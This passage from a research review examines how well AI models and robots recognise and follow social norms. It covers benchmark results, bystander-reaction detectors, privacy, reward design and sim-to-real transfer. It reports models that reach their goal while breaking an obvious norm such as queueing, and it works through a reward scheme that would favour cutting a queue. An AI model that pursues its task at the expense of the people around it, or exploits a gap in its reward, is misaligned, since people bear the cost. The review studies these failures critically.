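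Tests published later in 2026 suggest that models still fall short. A small model trained for *NormAct* (2026) named the applicable norm correctly in 67% of 550 scenes. In *NormGym* (2026), where an agent has to act on norms as well as notice them, Claude Opus 5 finished its task without breaking the norm in 55% of cases, compared with 88% for people.

### Stories in which the violation is obvious

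Models do much better when a scene is about one familiar norm. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models on 30 short stories, each presented both as text and as a four-panel comic strip. The stories cover knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual and giving up a seat to an elderly person. In some versions the character follows the norm, and in others they break it and are ignored, gently corrected or scolded.

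The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. They averaged 95.3% accuracy on text and 83.6% on pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 237 of 240 answers correct on text (98.75%) and 222 of 240 on pictures (92.5%). Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% on text and about 77% on pictures. For comparison, two outside evaluators who each checked one set of comic strips matched the researchers' answers 96% of the time.

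In the comic strips, the versions in which nobody objected to the violation were among those on which the models performed best, which suggests that the models did not rely only on complaints to recognise violations. The hardest version was one in which a bystander also scolds the other bystanders for not speaking up.

GPT-4o scored 92.5% on these illustrated stories and 39.8% on the videos of Rezaei and colleagues. The two tests measure different things, but much of the gap probably comes from how the scenes were made. Each story was written around a single norm and drawn so that the violation was visible. A camera on a delivery robot records hours in which nothing is wrong, and when something is, several norms may apply at once. A high score on the stories is good evidence that a model knows queue-jumping is rude, but weak evidence that it would notice a robot doing it in a lobby where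 half the people are waiting for someone rather than queuing.

### Detecting disapproval from movement

The reactions of people near a robot may reveal a violation that the scene does not. In *Perceived Appropriateness*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, Zhou (2025) proposes that a robot estimate, from moment to moment, how appropriate a person finds its behaviour.

Thirty people each walked along a narrow 7.5 m path eight times while a hidden operator steered a robot around them. Among other things, the robot blocked the path, sped up unexpectedly or stood still. Afterwards they watched recordings of themselves in two-second clips and rated the robot's behaviour in each, from −3 (completely inappropriate) to 3 (completely appropriate). They also rated their own emotions and attention. This produced 922 rated clips. The complaints they ticked most often were that the robot blocked the path, left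 them less space or did something sudden.

For each clip, a program computed 30 numbers describing the robot's motion and 360 describing the person's, from head speed to the bend of the elbows. Machine-learning models then had to sort the clips into a lower and an upper group. Accuracy depended on what information they had:

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| robot's and person's motion | 63% |
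| motion, plus emotion and attention predicted from it | 68% |
| motion, plus emotion and attention as reported by the person | 79% |

Always guessing the larger group would have been right between 50% and 60% of the time, so 63% is a modest result. A robot in the street couldn't achieve the 79%, because it can't ask passers-by how they feel. Zhou treats that figure as an upper bound on how much emotion and attention could help. Even this bound may be too high, because participants rated their feelings and the robot's behaviour in the same sitting, and someone in a bad mood may have marked both down. The rise to 68% is more relevant, but the program predicted emotion and attention from the movement data it already had. The gain came from using that data better, so it doesn't show what faces or voices would add.

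The grouping makes the task look more like violation detection than it was, because the lower group covered ratings from −3 to 1 and so included clips that people found neutral or slightly appropriate. With this division, the model used for the table caught about 70% of the lower group and wrongly flagged about 40% of the upper group. Ending the lower group at 0 instead raised these figures to 78% and 49%.

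A false alarm rate of 40% is far too high where violations are rare. Suppose a robot has 1,000 encounters and annoys someone in 20 of them. A detector that catches 70% of violations would flag 14 of those 20, but it would also raise 392 false alarms among the other 980, so only about one alarm in 29 would be correct.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the robot does next. In a further study, 12 people reported 139 instances of inappropriate movement and mostly wanted the robot to move to the side and stop, whatever it had done wrong. A robot could do this without knowing which norm it had broken. But if it pulled over for two in every five people who had no complaint, it would stop constantly, and unexplained stops confused travellers around the cleaning robots at the airport.

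### Detecting errors from faces and voices

Most research on reading reactions concerns robot errors in general. The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) dataset contains webcam recordings of 45 people watching videos at home. Forty of the videos show a robot or a person failing at something, and six show nothing going wrong. A detector must classify which kind of video is playing from the viewer's face alone.

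*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset for a competition. Its baseline, a neural network trained directly on the video frames, had a balanced accuracy of 50.4% on people who were not in its training data, where guessing gives 50%. The published scores imply that the baseline flagged 259 of the 283 failure clips and also 39 of the 43 clips in which nothing went wrong, a false alarm rate of 91%. By these counts, it was right less often than a program that labelled every clip a failure would have been.

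Three teams entered valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one part of the competition, though the organisers' report doesn't give the margins. The dataset has so few uneventful clips that a model has little chance to learn what people's faces look like when nothing is bothering them, whereas in public most clips would be uneventful.

The previous year's competition, described by Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, used about 16 hours of conversations between people and a social robot or voice assistant. Entrants could use facial movements, head position, tone of voice and the words spoken. The organisers separated errors by the system's own standards, such as failing to reply, from moments when the user interrupted to correct it:

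| Target | Share caught by the baseline | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| errors by the system's standards | 39.5% | 163 |
| corrections by the user | 29.0% | 97 |

These figures come from 20 test conversations, which would total about three hours at the dataset's average conversation length. The baseline therefore raised nearly one false alarm a minute when looking for system errors, and it missed most of the actual errors. Two teams did better than the baseline on both targets.

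Better sensors help somewhat. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched videos of failures and uneventful scenes while wearing a neckband with cameras pointed at the chin. A detector using these images outperformed ones that used ordinary video, and it worked especially well on people whose other reactions were in its training data. This method is hard to apply to delivery robots because the strangers they meet don't wear neckbands.

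Most of these experiments also involve errors that are easier to notice than bad manners. A robot's fall during a football game is obvious, but a robot that boards an elevator out of turn may seem to be working perfectly. Zhou cites research in which people moved their faces, heads, bodies and eyes more during technical failures than during violations of social norms. A detector trained on failures would therefore be tuned to stronger reactions than norm violations usually produce.

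### Silence, laughter and novelty

Bystanders often show no reaction to a violation, as in many of the queues Milgram studied, and even better cameras cannot detect a reaction that people don't show.

People also react when a robot has done nothing wrong. Three of the 30 people in the Delft experiment seemed disoriented and uncomfortable around the robot even when it stood still, while another was content whatever it did. Someone who stops, stares and takes out a phone may be annoyed, or may never have seen a delivery robot before.

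Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, studied such reactions outside the laboratory. They left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as brewing without a cup. They recorded 49 people in 39 visits, during which the robot made 43 errors. People laughed at 35% of the errors, but in 33% of visits they also laughed at moments unrelated to an error. Visits last minutes and errors are brief, so laughter was probably more frequent around errors, but a laugh would still be poor evidence that the robot had made a mistake.

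People also reacted to other people, phones and their surroundings. Groups reacted more than individuals, and more of what they said had nothing to do with the robot. But customers often said aloud what had gone wrong. A remark such as "it forgot the cup" is more useful for detection than frowns, because it identifies the problem.

These people had ordered a drink from the robot, so they had a reason to watch it closely. Bystanders on a pavement have less reason to watch and nobody to explain the problem to, so their signals are likely to be weaker and at least as noisy.

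### What combining the two would add

The scene could explain a person's reaction. If a woman frowns as a robot rolls in front of her at the elevator, the robot is probably the cause, but it probably isn't when it is three metres away and her phone is ringing. Reactions could also be used to correct a model that describes a scene accurately but applies the wrong norm.

How much this would help depends on the false alarms. Take the same 1,000 encounters with 20 violations, and suppose a scene-reading model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless encounters. It would raise 16 genuine alarms and 98 false ones. Now suppose the robot counts a violation only if a reaction detector with the Delft error rates agrees, and that the two make their mistakes independently:

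| Method | Violations caught (of 20) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| reactions only | 14 | 392 | 3% |
| scene only | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| both must agree | 11 | 39 | 22% |

The combination removes more than half of the false alarms but misses about five violations that the scene model caught. These would tend to be the ones people put up with in silence.

People's reactions are more promising for comparing places than for judging single encounters. Suppose a robot waits for orders at the same spot beside a café door and meets 200 people there, and a detector flags 70% of those who mind and 40% of those who don't. It will flag about 80 people if nobody minds and about 110 if half of them do. Chance would typically shift these totals by only about seven, so the difference would be clear even though many individual alarms were wrong. The operator could then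 move the waiting spot and see whether the number fell. This works only if the false alarm rate stays the same, so the comparison should cover similar hours and crowds.

Software could also use people's reactions to choose clips for human review. A reviewer who watches the 20 seconds before a cluster of alarms can see whether the robot blocked the door, so the software doesn't have to work out the norm. A blocked ramp or door, though, should trigger an alarm even when no reaction is detected, because people who turn back from a distance leave no reaction to detect.

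### What it costs to film passers-by

Reading faces requires filming them, and bystanders have not agreed to that. To address consent, Stiber and colleagues taped off the area where the coffee robot recorded people and put up signs there and on the hallway doors. The camera that watched for approaching customers stored no video. The researchers kept recordings only of people who gave written consent, and excluded what passers-by said.

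A delivery robot's recording area moves along the pavement with it, so a pedestrian who wanted to avoid being recorded would have to cross the road. The monitoring would then itself be an imposition.

Researchers also face a conflict between privacy and accuracy. Cao and colleagues protected the people in their recordings by releasing only 581 computed features, such as the intensity of particular facial movements. A year later, Parreira and colleagues released the raw videos because the computed features had limited what entrants could try, but entrants had to sign an agreement not to share the videos. The people in those videos had volunteered for a study, whereas passers-by in a public space have not agreed to take part in one.

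Reading the scene is less intrusive than reading people's reactions, though it still involves a camera. A robot can use people's positions and the direction they are facing to judge whether it is blocking a door, so it could blur faces or use a depth sensor. The Delft detector used 18 points on the body and did not analyse facial expressions. In either case, the robot could process the images on board and keep only a count of suspected violations.

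An operator could learn which waiting spots annoy people by recording at selected doors for a few weeks, with signs and an independent review. Continuous face analysis on every robot would be much harder to justify, at least while most of its alarms would be false.

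## Norm competence in simulation and its transfer to real settings

A robot that recognises a norm must also follow it while doing its job. Developers mostly train and test robots for this in simulation, where a robot can make thousands of mistakes without disturbing real people. In simulated scenes, AI models often break an obvious norm to complete a task unless someone reminds them of it. Robots trained in simulation can now reach a goal among real people, but it is much less clear whether people find them well behaved, partly because the simulation scores and human ratings are mostly for different robots.

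### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

*NormAct* tests whether a model follows a norm that nobody has mentioned. It has 550 scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, and in every scene the model can reach its goal politely or rudely. In the queueing task, for instance, it has to fetch a toy bear from a pickup point where several people are already in line. The model sees the scene from the robot's position and replies with a list of actions, such as moving to an object, speaking to someone or resting. The benchmark scores separately whether those actions achieved the goal and whether they followed the norm.

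The researchers ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene. The instruction first gave only the goal, then added a general reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and finally stated the exact rule. With only the goal to go on, the models reached it in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of these 1,650 trials, they reached the goal and broke the norm. The general reminder raised norm-following to 43.9% and the exact rule raised it to 63.8%, but the averages hide large differences between tasks:

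| Task | Goal only | General reminder | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| using the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| letting an elderly companion rest first | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
| not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |

Even when given the exact rule not to cut in line, the models failed two thirds of the time, so ignorance of the norm can't be the main reason for those failures. The models may not have identified the end of the queue, or may have treated going to the pickup point as joining it. The scoring is also strict, because the robot has to go to the end of the line or wait there. A robot that stood politely to one side until everyone had left would presumably fail.

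The 97% score for giving way is misleadingly high, because a robot can pass the test without stepping aside for anyone. In the task, another person is near the toy bear that the robot wants. The robot passes if it speaks to this person before taking the bear, or never takes it. Speaking to the person also counts as reaching the goal, so a single sentence is enough to pass both checks. The exact rule given to the model even includes communicating politely with people who block its path. The delivery robots in Seoul, which asked pedestrians in a polite voice to let them pass, might have done well on this test.

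When the models had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, giving them the exact rule made them more compliant but less useful. The share of trials in which they asked someone and interrupted nobody fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In many of the other trials, they apparently avoided interrupting by asking nobody. Across all tasks, giving the models the exact rule reduced failures to notice the norm from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, but failures to balance the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. Another AI model classified the failures, and a researcher who checked 120 of its labels agreed with 81% of them.

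Newer models have since replaced all three, so current ones would probably score higher. But in the later *NormGym*, Claude Opus 5 still did much worse than people.

### Describing the scene or supplying the rules

A designer could try to improve a robot's manners by giving it a large rule book or by pointing out what matters in the scene. The *NormAct* researchers compared these approaches with Gemini 3 Pro:

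| Extra information | Norm followed | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21.6% | 77.6% |
| five norms retrieved from a collection of over 150,000 | 24.5% | 83.6% |
| hint from a small model trained for the purpose | 50.2% | 74.2% |
| written description of the relevant facts | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| exact rule | 70.4% | 74.9% |

The description for the queueing task was only that several people were standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. Descriptions like this helped almost as much as the rule itself, while the retrieved norms hardly helped. The researchers conclude that the models have more difficulty with identifying the relevant visual evidence than with knowledge of the norms.

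This seems to contradict the tests on first-person videos by Rezaei and colleagues, in which models mostly perceived the scene correctly but prioritised the wrong norm. Both findings can hold if the difficulty lies in recognising which parts of a perceived scene matter for a norm. A model may see four people standing near a counter without treating them as a queue that affects its own task. A description that singles out the queue from dozens of other details already contains part of the reasoning about norms.

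Some descriptions also go beyond facts. The one about a ball in someone's bedroom includes an instruction to consider whether to enter, which is close to stating the rule. The comparison may also underestimate the rule book, because nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene, and a better search might have found more useful ones.

### When the person ahead stops

Other models steer a robot from camera images instead of choosing from a list of actions. *Beyond Isolation* examines what four of them do when a simulated pedestrian pauses, apparently while the robot is following that person. For comparison, human operators steered the robot through the same kind of situation:

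| Driver | Waited correctly | Abandoned the person | Intruded | Overshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human operator | 81.8% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
| OmniNav | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Uni-NaVid | 29.4% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 5.9% |
| MTU3D | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| PoliFormer | 13.3% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |

PoliFormer never intruded on the person who had paused, but it gave up following in 86.7% of cases. It spent 14.8% of its time within 1.2 m of people, the smallest share of the four models, compared with 34.3% for Uni-NaVid. A score based only on distance would therefore rank PoliFormer as the best behaved, even though it waited least often.

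The samples were probably small. For example, all of Uni-NaVid's percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, and OmniNav's are consistent with as few as eight pauses. The order of the models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and the human operators is large. Waiting also matters in an elevator lobby, where a guest may stop to look for a key and still expect to board first.

### What the reward leaves out

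If a model's output is to join a queue, a program must still drive the robot there. This program, called a policy, turns information about the surroundings into a speed and a direction several times a second. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries out movements and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The training software then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

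Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *HEIGHT*, trained a policy for crowded rooms with narrow passages. At every step of 0.1 seconds, the robot receives one of the following:

- 20 points if it has reached its goal.
- −20 points if it has hit a person or an object.
- d − 0.25 points if the nearest person or object is at a distance d of less than 0.25 m.
- Otherwise, 4 points for every metre by which it has come closer to its goal.

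It also loses 0.025 points for each step, and a little more for spinning. A robot that drives straight towards its goal at its top speed of 0.5 m/s advances 5 cm per step and earns 0.2 − 0.025 = 0.175 points. If it passes someone with a gap of 15 cm, it loses 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125 points per step. There is no penalty for a gap of 30 cm.

If the robot has to wait 20 seconds for its turn at a counter, the time penalty alone takes away 200 × 0.025 = 5 points, a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal. If it pushes in and stays 30 cm from everyone, it avoids most of that loss and receives no penalty for rudeness. This reward would therefore favour cutting the queue if the training scenes contained one. The robot also loses points for blocking a doorway, but it loses the same number whether or not anyone else is in the building.

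Penalising a robot for breaking a norm doesn't necessarily teach it the norm, and can make its behaviour worse. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, trained a policy with a reward that penalised contact with people but not closeness. In one variant, they added a penalty that started at 1.2 m from a person and grew until the distance was 0.45 m. The share of successful runs fell from 91.4% to 85.0%, and collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5% of runs. The robot also spent more time within 1.2 m of people, 0.42 seconds per run instead of 0.19. A milder penalty might have worked better.

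### Simulated people who never mind

Training also depends on the simulated pedestrians, which many simulators move with the imaginary forces of the social force model or with optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). In ORCA, each party calculates a velocity that avoids a collision, assuming that the other will do its share to avoid it. Both kinds of pedestrian have a destination and a size, but neither model represents whose turn it is or whether a pedestrian is annoyed.

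If simulated pedestrians always make way, a robot can learn to drive straight at them. To avoid an "extremely aggressive policy" that forces everyone to yield, Liu and colleagues made 80% of their moving pedestrians ignore the robot and only 20% react to it. This precaution is sensible, but it means most of the crowd walks as if the robot weren't there.

Their simulator also hides obstruction. When a pedestrian has been stuck in front of a narrow passage for more than ten steps, or one second, the program gives that pedestrian a new random destination. A real customer who turned away from a blocked café door would still want to get in. The pedestrian's lost time doesn't affect the reward, even if the robot was blocking the passage.

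Wang and colleagues used recorded pedestrians instead. They used software to identify the walkable ground and each visible person's path in 44 first-person walking videos from 29 cities. The simulated robot moves freely through the reconstructed scene, while the pedestrians repeat their recorded paths and never step aside for it. If the robot stops where someone is about to walk, that person walks into it, so the simulation penalizes some kinds of obstruction as collisions.

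The researchers trained two further policies on the same scenes with pedestrians who react to the robot. One used social forces. The other used Trajectron++, a model that learns from recorded paths and takes the robot's past movement into account when it predicts where people will go next. They then tested all three in Arena, a separate simulator with crowds that follow social forces:

| Pedestrians during training | Success in Arena | Hit a pedestrian |
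|---|---|---|
| recorded paths | 81.2% | 13.8% |
| Trajectron++ | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| social forces | 58.1% | 39.4% |

The policy trained with social forces did worst, even though Arena's pedestrians follow the same kind of rule. It may have learned to rely on people moving away, and Arena's pedestrians may have done so less readily. A policy trained on recorded paths can't learn to rely on people moving away.

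Trajectron++ includes the robot's influence on people, but it learned that influence from videos filmed by someone on foot. Its simulated crowd therefore reacts to the robot as if it were another pedestrian. In Seoul, people often treated robots differently from pedestrians, consistently yielding to them or walking up to pat them.

More lifelike bodies solve only part of the problem. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians with 24 movable joints, who can turn, run and look around. A program trained on recorded human paths plans where they go, and a second one moves their joints. In tests with 3 to 15 pedestrians per scene, 88.7% of their walks succeeded and 7.8% ended in a collision with another agent. When a social force model planned the paths instead, 17.2% ended in such a collision. Real pedestrians very rarely walk into each other, so even the lower collision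 rate is still unrealistically high.

Visible bodies could still help a robot follow norms, because it needs to see which way people are facing to recognise a conversation or a queue. But the training rewarded these simulated pedestrians for following a path and moving like real people, not for objecting to a robot's behaviour.

Real pedestrians often step aside for robots, so a robot trained in simulation could learn that it never has to yield, even if the simulator copied human movement perfectly. To prevent this, the simulator would also have to penalize the robot for inconveniencing people, for example by counting how often they had to change course or how long they waited.

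### Three levels of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" to mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. It can mean that a policy still works in another simulator, that it gets a physical robot to its goal, or that people who meet the robot judge that it behaves well. Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, a robot can reach its goal while annoying the people it passes.

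| Source | Setting | Result | Evidence on norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | their own simulator | 92.6% success | 0.24 s per run within 1.2 m of people |
| Wang and colleagues | Arena | 81.2% success | 10.6 s per run within 1.2 m of people |
| Wang and colleagues | physical robot | 19 of 20 runs | whether it came within 0.3 m of anyone |
| Xia and colleagues | physical robot | two demonstrations | description only |
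| *Beyond Isolation* | physical robot and simulated copy of the scene | similar behaviour in both | none |
| *RESONATE* | physical robot | 278 of 320 runs | distances and human ratings |

### From one simulator to another

When Wang and colleagues moved their policy to Arena, its success rate fell by about 11 percentage points, which is a fairly good result for an unfamiliar simulator. The strongest competitor, Liu and colleagues' policy, succeeded in 75.0% of the same 160 scenarios.

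The time the policy spent close to people changed far more than its success rate. In its own simulator, it spent 0.24 seconds per run within 1.2 m of someone, and a successful run took about 12 seconds. In Arena, it spent 10.6 seconds that close, and a run took about 46 seconds. The share of time in people's personal zone rose from roughly 2% to 23%. The policy may not have behaved any worse in Arena, because there were up to 14 pedestrians and the robot drove less than half as fast. But a developer relying on the original simulator's figure would have badly underestimated how much time the robot would spend close to people in Arena.

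Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to make brief close passes because such passes are common in the walking videos. If so, it is following a descriptive norm among pedestrians. That norm may not suit a robot, since people who tolerate another pedestrian passing close to them may still object when a robot does it.

Measurement errors make the closeness figures even less certain. As a check, the researchers sent a simulated robot along the path of the person who had filmed each video. The simulator recorded a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of episodes, although the people filming had presumably walked into hardly anyone. The robot's rectangular outline may be larger than a person's, and the software may have misplaced some pedestrians. In either case, a simulator that records collisions on so many ordinary walks cannot reliably show whether a robot passed slightly too close.

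### Onto a physical robot

A policy can fail on a physical robot because the sensors are noisier, the motors slower or the floor less even than in simulation. Researchers often reduce these differences by giving the policy only simple information. Wang and colleagues supply a map of walkable ground, the goal, the robot's last command, and the positions and velocities of up to 20 people. Liu and colleagues also reduce each person to a position and a velocity, explaining that gait and appearance are difficult to simulate accurately. On the physical robot they leave out the velocity because it is hard to estimate.

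This makes it easier for a policy to work on a physical robot, but it removes most of the information the robot would need to follow norms about doorways and queues. Two people in conversation and two strangers waiting for a bus can have identical positions and velocities. A walkable patch of floor looks the same on the map whether or not it is the only way into a café. Xia and colleagues' policy does at least use camera images to estimate which way people are facing.

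The stripped-down approach gets robots to their goals. Wang and colleagues tested their policy on a four-legged robot, without further training, in one indoor and one outdoor scene. The robot had to travel 8 to 10 m while people walked towards it or across its path according to a script. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and failed once, when it was too slow to get out of an approaching person's way. The version trained with Trajectron++ pedestrians succeeded in 15, and a conventional controller that treated people as obstacles without a velocity succeeded in 8. With only 20 runs, the policy's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

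The physical robot succeeded more often than the simulated one in Arena, but its runs were half as long and its encounters simpler. A run counted as successful only if the robot stayed at least 0.3 m from people, so the researchers checked one norm, but only as pass or fail. The researchers didn't report how close the robot came in the successful runs or ask the people in the scripted encounters what they thought of it.

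Xia and colleagues describe two runs of a wheeled robot trained in their simulator, one through a busy school corridor and one through a crowded lobby. In the corridor, the robot shifted slightly to one side and left an oncoming pedestrian room to pass. In the lobby, it steered out of a tight spot between two people and an obstacle, which the researchers say minimised disruption to those nearby. Both runs are encouraging, but the researchers give no success rate, distances or ratings, and two runs are too few to show how often the robot behaves like this.

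Liu and colleagues also report that their policy worked in narrow corridors and densely packed public spaces after training in a fairly crude simulator. Such results suggest that simulation training probably has some use outside the laboratory, but they provide much less evidence about whether the robot behaves politely there.

*Beyond Isolation* comes closer to a direct comparison. It ran Uni-NaVid on a wheeled robot in a real place and in a simulated reconstruction of it, with the same instructions, and found similar behaviour in both. It compared the runs only by eye and computed no norm scores.

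### Among people who rate the robot

*RESONATE* includes people's ratings of how well a real robot follows social norms, which the transfer studies mostly leave out. The researchers drove a small wheeled robot through eight scenarios with one to three people in a 4 by 5 m laboratory area. They tested eight control programs five times in each scenario, for a total of 320 runs. Thirty participants rated the robot from 1 to 5 for safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight in avoiding people. Friendliness meant complying with expected social norms, such as keeping right in a corridor and not cutting in front of people.

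The most revealing scenario for obstruction was a narrow turn, where the robot had to enter a passage while a person was coming out. The table covers two families of programs: DWA, which picks the best speed and turning rate for the next moment, and MPPI, which compares many possible paths further ahead. Programs marked "with social cost" also favor movements that keep the forces in the social force model low.

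| Program | Runs completed | Average distance to nearest person | Safety | Friendliness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 2.60 | 2.30 | 3.10 |
| DWA with social cost | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 3.62 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.90 |
| MPPI with social cost | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.90 |

DWA with social cost kept the largest distance of all eight programs, and participants thought it fairly safe. But it failed in four of its five runs because it stopped in the turn just as the pedestrian appeared. Participants gave it the lowest possible score for naturalness and one of the lowest for friendliness. A developer who compared the programs only by distance would still have chosen it.

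It scored lower on naturalness than both MPPI versions in the table, and this was the only difference in human ratings in the whole testbed that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers acknowledge that five runs per combination give limited statistical power, and they describe their other rating-based rankings as tendencies. One such tendency is that people often liked MPPI with social cost best, including in three of the four simplest scenarios.

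Two of the eight programs, ORCA and social forces, moved the robot by the same rules that move many simulated pedestrians. People often found the robot hesitant and unnatural under these programs. When it passed one oncoming person in a hallway, ORCA got the lowest naturalness score of all, 1.60, though both programs did well at overtaking. Some of the awkwardness may come from the robot's wheels, which keep it from moving sideways as simulated pedestrians usually can. Still, if a robot that moves like a simulated pedestrian seems odd to people, developers should hesitate to use simulated pedestrians as stand-ins for people.

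The participants were Italian volunteers rather than ordinary bystanders. They were aged 20 to 40, three quarters were men, and most had some familiarity with robots. In seven of the scenarios, they treated the robot as another person and changed course only to avoid a collision. They also did not need to get anywhere, unlike a traveller catching a train.

The testbed contains no policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers had planned to include some, but report that most of those trained with social costs worked poorly in real conditions and usually failed to navigate. Another popular policy could update its commands only once every two seconds on the robot's computer. These results conflict somewhat with the 19 successful runs of the policy trained on walking videos, but that policy is newer, has only 1.6 million adjustable values and received simplified information, any of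 which could explain why it did better.

The human ratings cover conventional programs, while the detailed results on transfer come mainly from learned policies. *RESONATE* also reports no simulated runs of its scenarios, so we can't tell from its ratings whether a simulator would have predicted which robot people preferred.

### An experiment that would connect the scores

To test whether norm competence transfers from simulation to real settings, researchers would have to run the same policies in simulation and among people, and score both with the same measures. They could use a café doorway, an elevator lobby and a corridor, with a simulated copy of each. They would need at least eight policies, some learned and some conventional, including a few that earlier tests suggest produce inconsiderate behavior.

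The researchers would first run every policy in simulation and publish its predicted scores. The scores should include the distance the robot keeps from people, the time people lose at the door, the number of waiting people the robot pushes past at the elevator, and how much it leaves others to do the avoiding. The researchers would then run the unchanged policies in the real places, in random order and at comparable times of day. An overhead camera could supply the same measures, and an interviewer who didn't know which policy was running could ask a random sample of passers-by to rate the robot.

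If the simulated and real scores agree, the robot's behaviour has transferred. If the scores also agree with the ratings, they measure something people care about. A simulator could pass only one of these tests, for example by correctly predicting distances that have little to do with whether people thought the robot was rude.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than existing ones. To reliably distinguish a policy that blocks the door in 5% of encounters from one that does so in 10%, researchers would need about 430 encounters with each. With only eight policies, the rankings from simulation and from people would need a rank correlation of about 0.74 or more for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 20 policies, about 0.45 would be enough.

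If the scores disagreed, the researchers could look for the cause by replaying the real people's recorded paths in the simulator. If the simulated robot then behaved like the real one, the original simulated pedestrians probably caused the disagreement. If it still behaved differently, the cause would more likely be the sensors, the motors or the map. The replay would work best for short stretches, because the recorded people were reacting to what the real robot did.

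The passers-by would not have volunteered for the experiment, so the researchers should cause only brief inconveniences, keep someone close enough to stop the robot, and avoid ramps and other places where some people have no alternative route. They could test obstruction of wheelchair users separately, with volunteers who know that the robot may block them.
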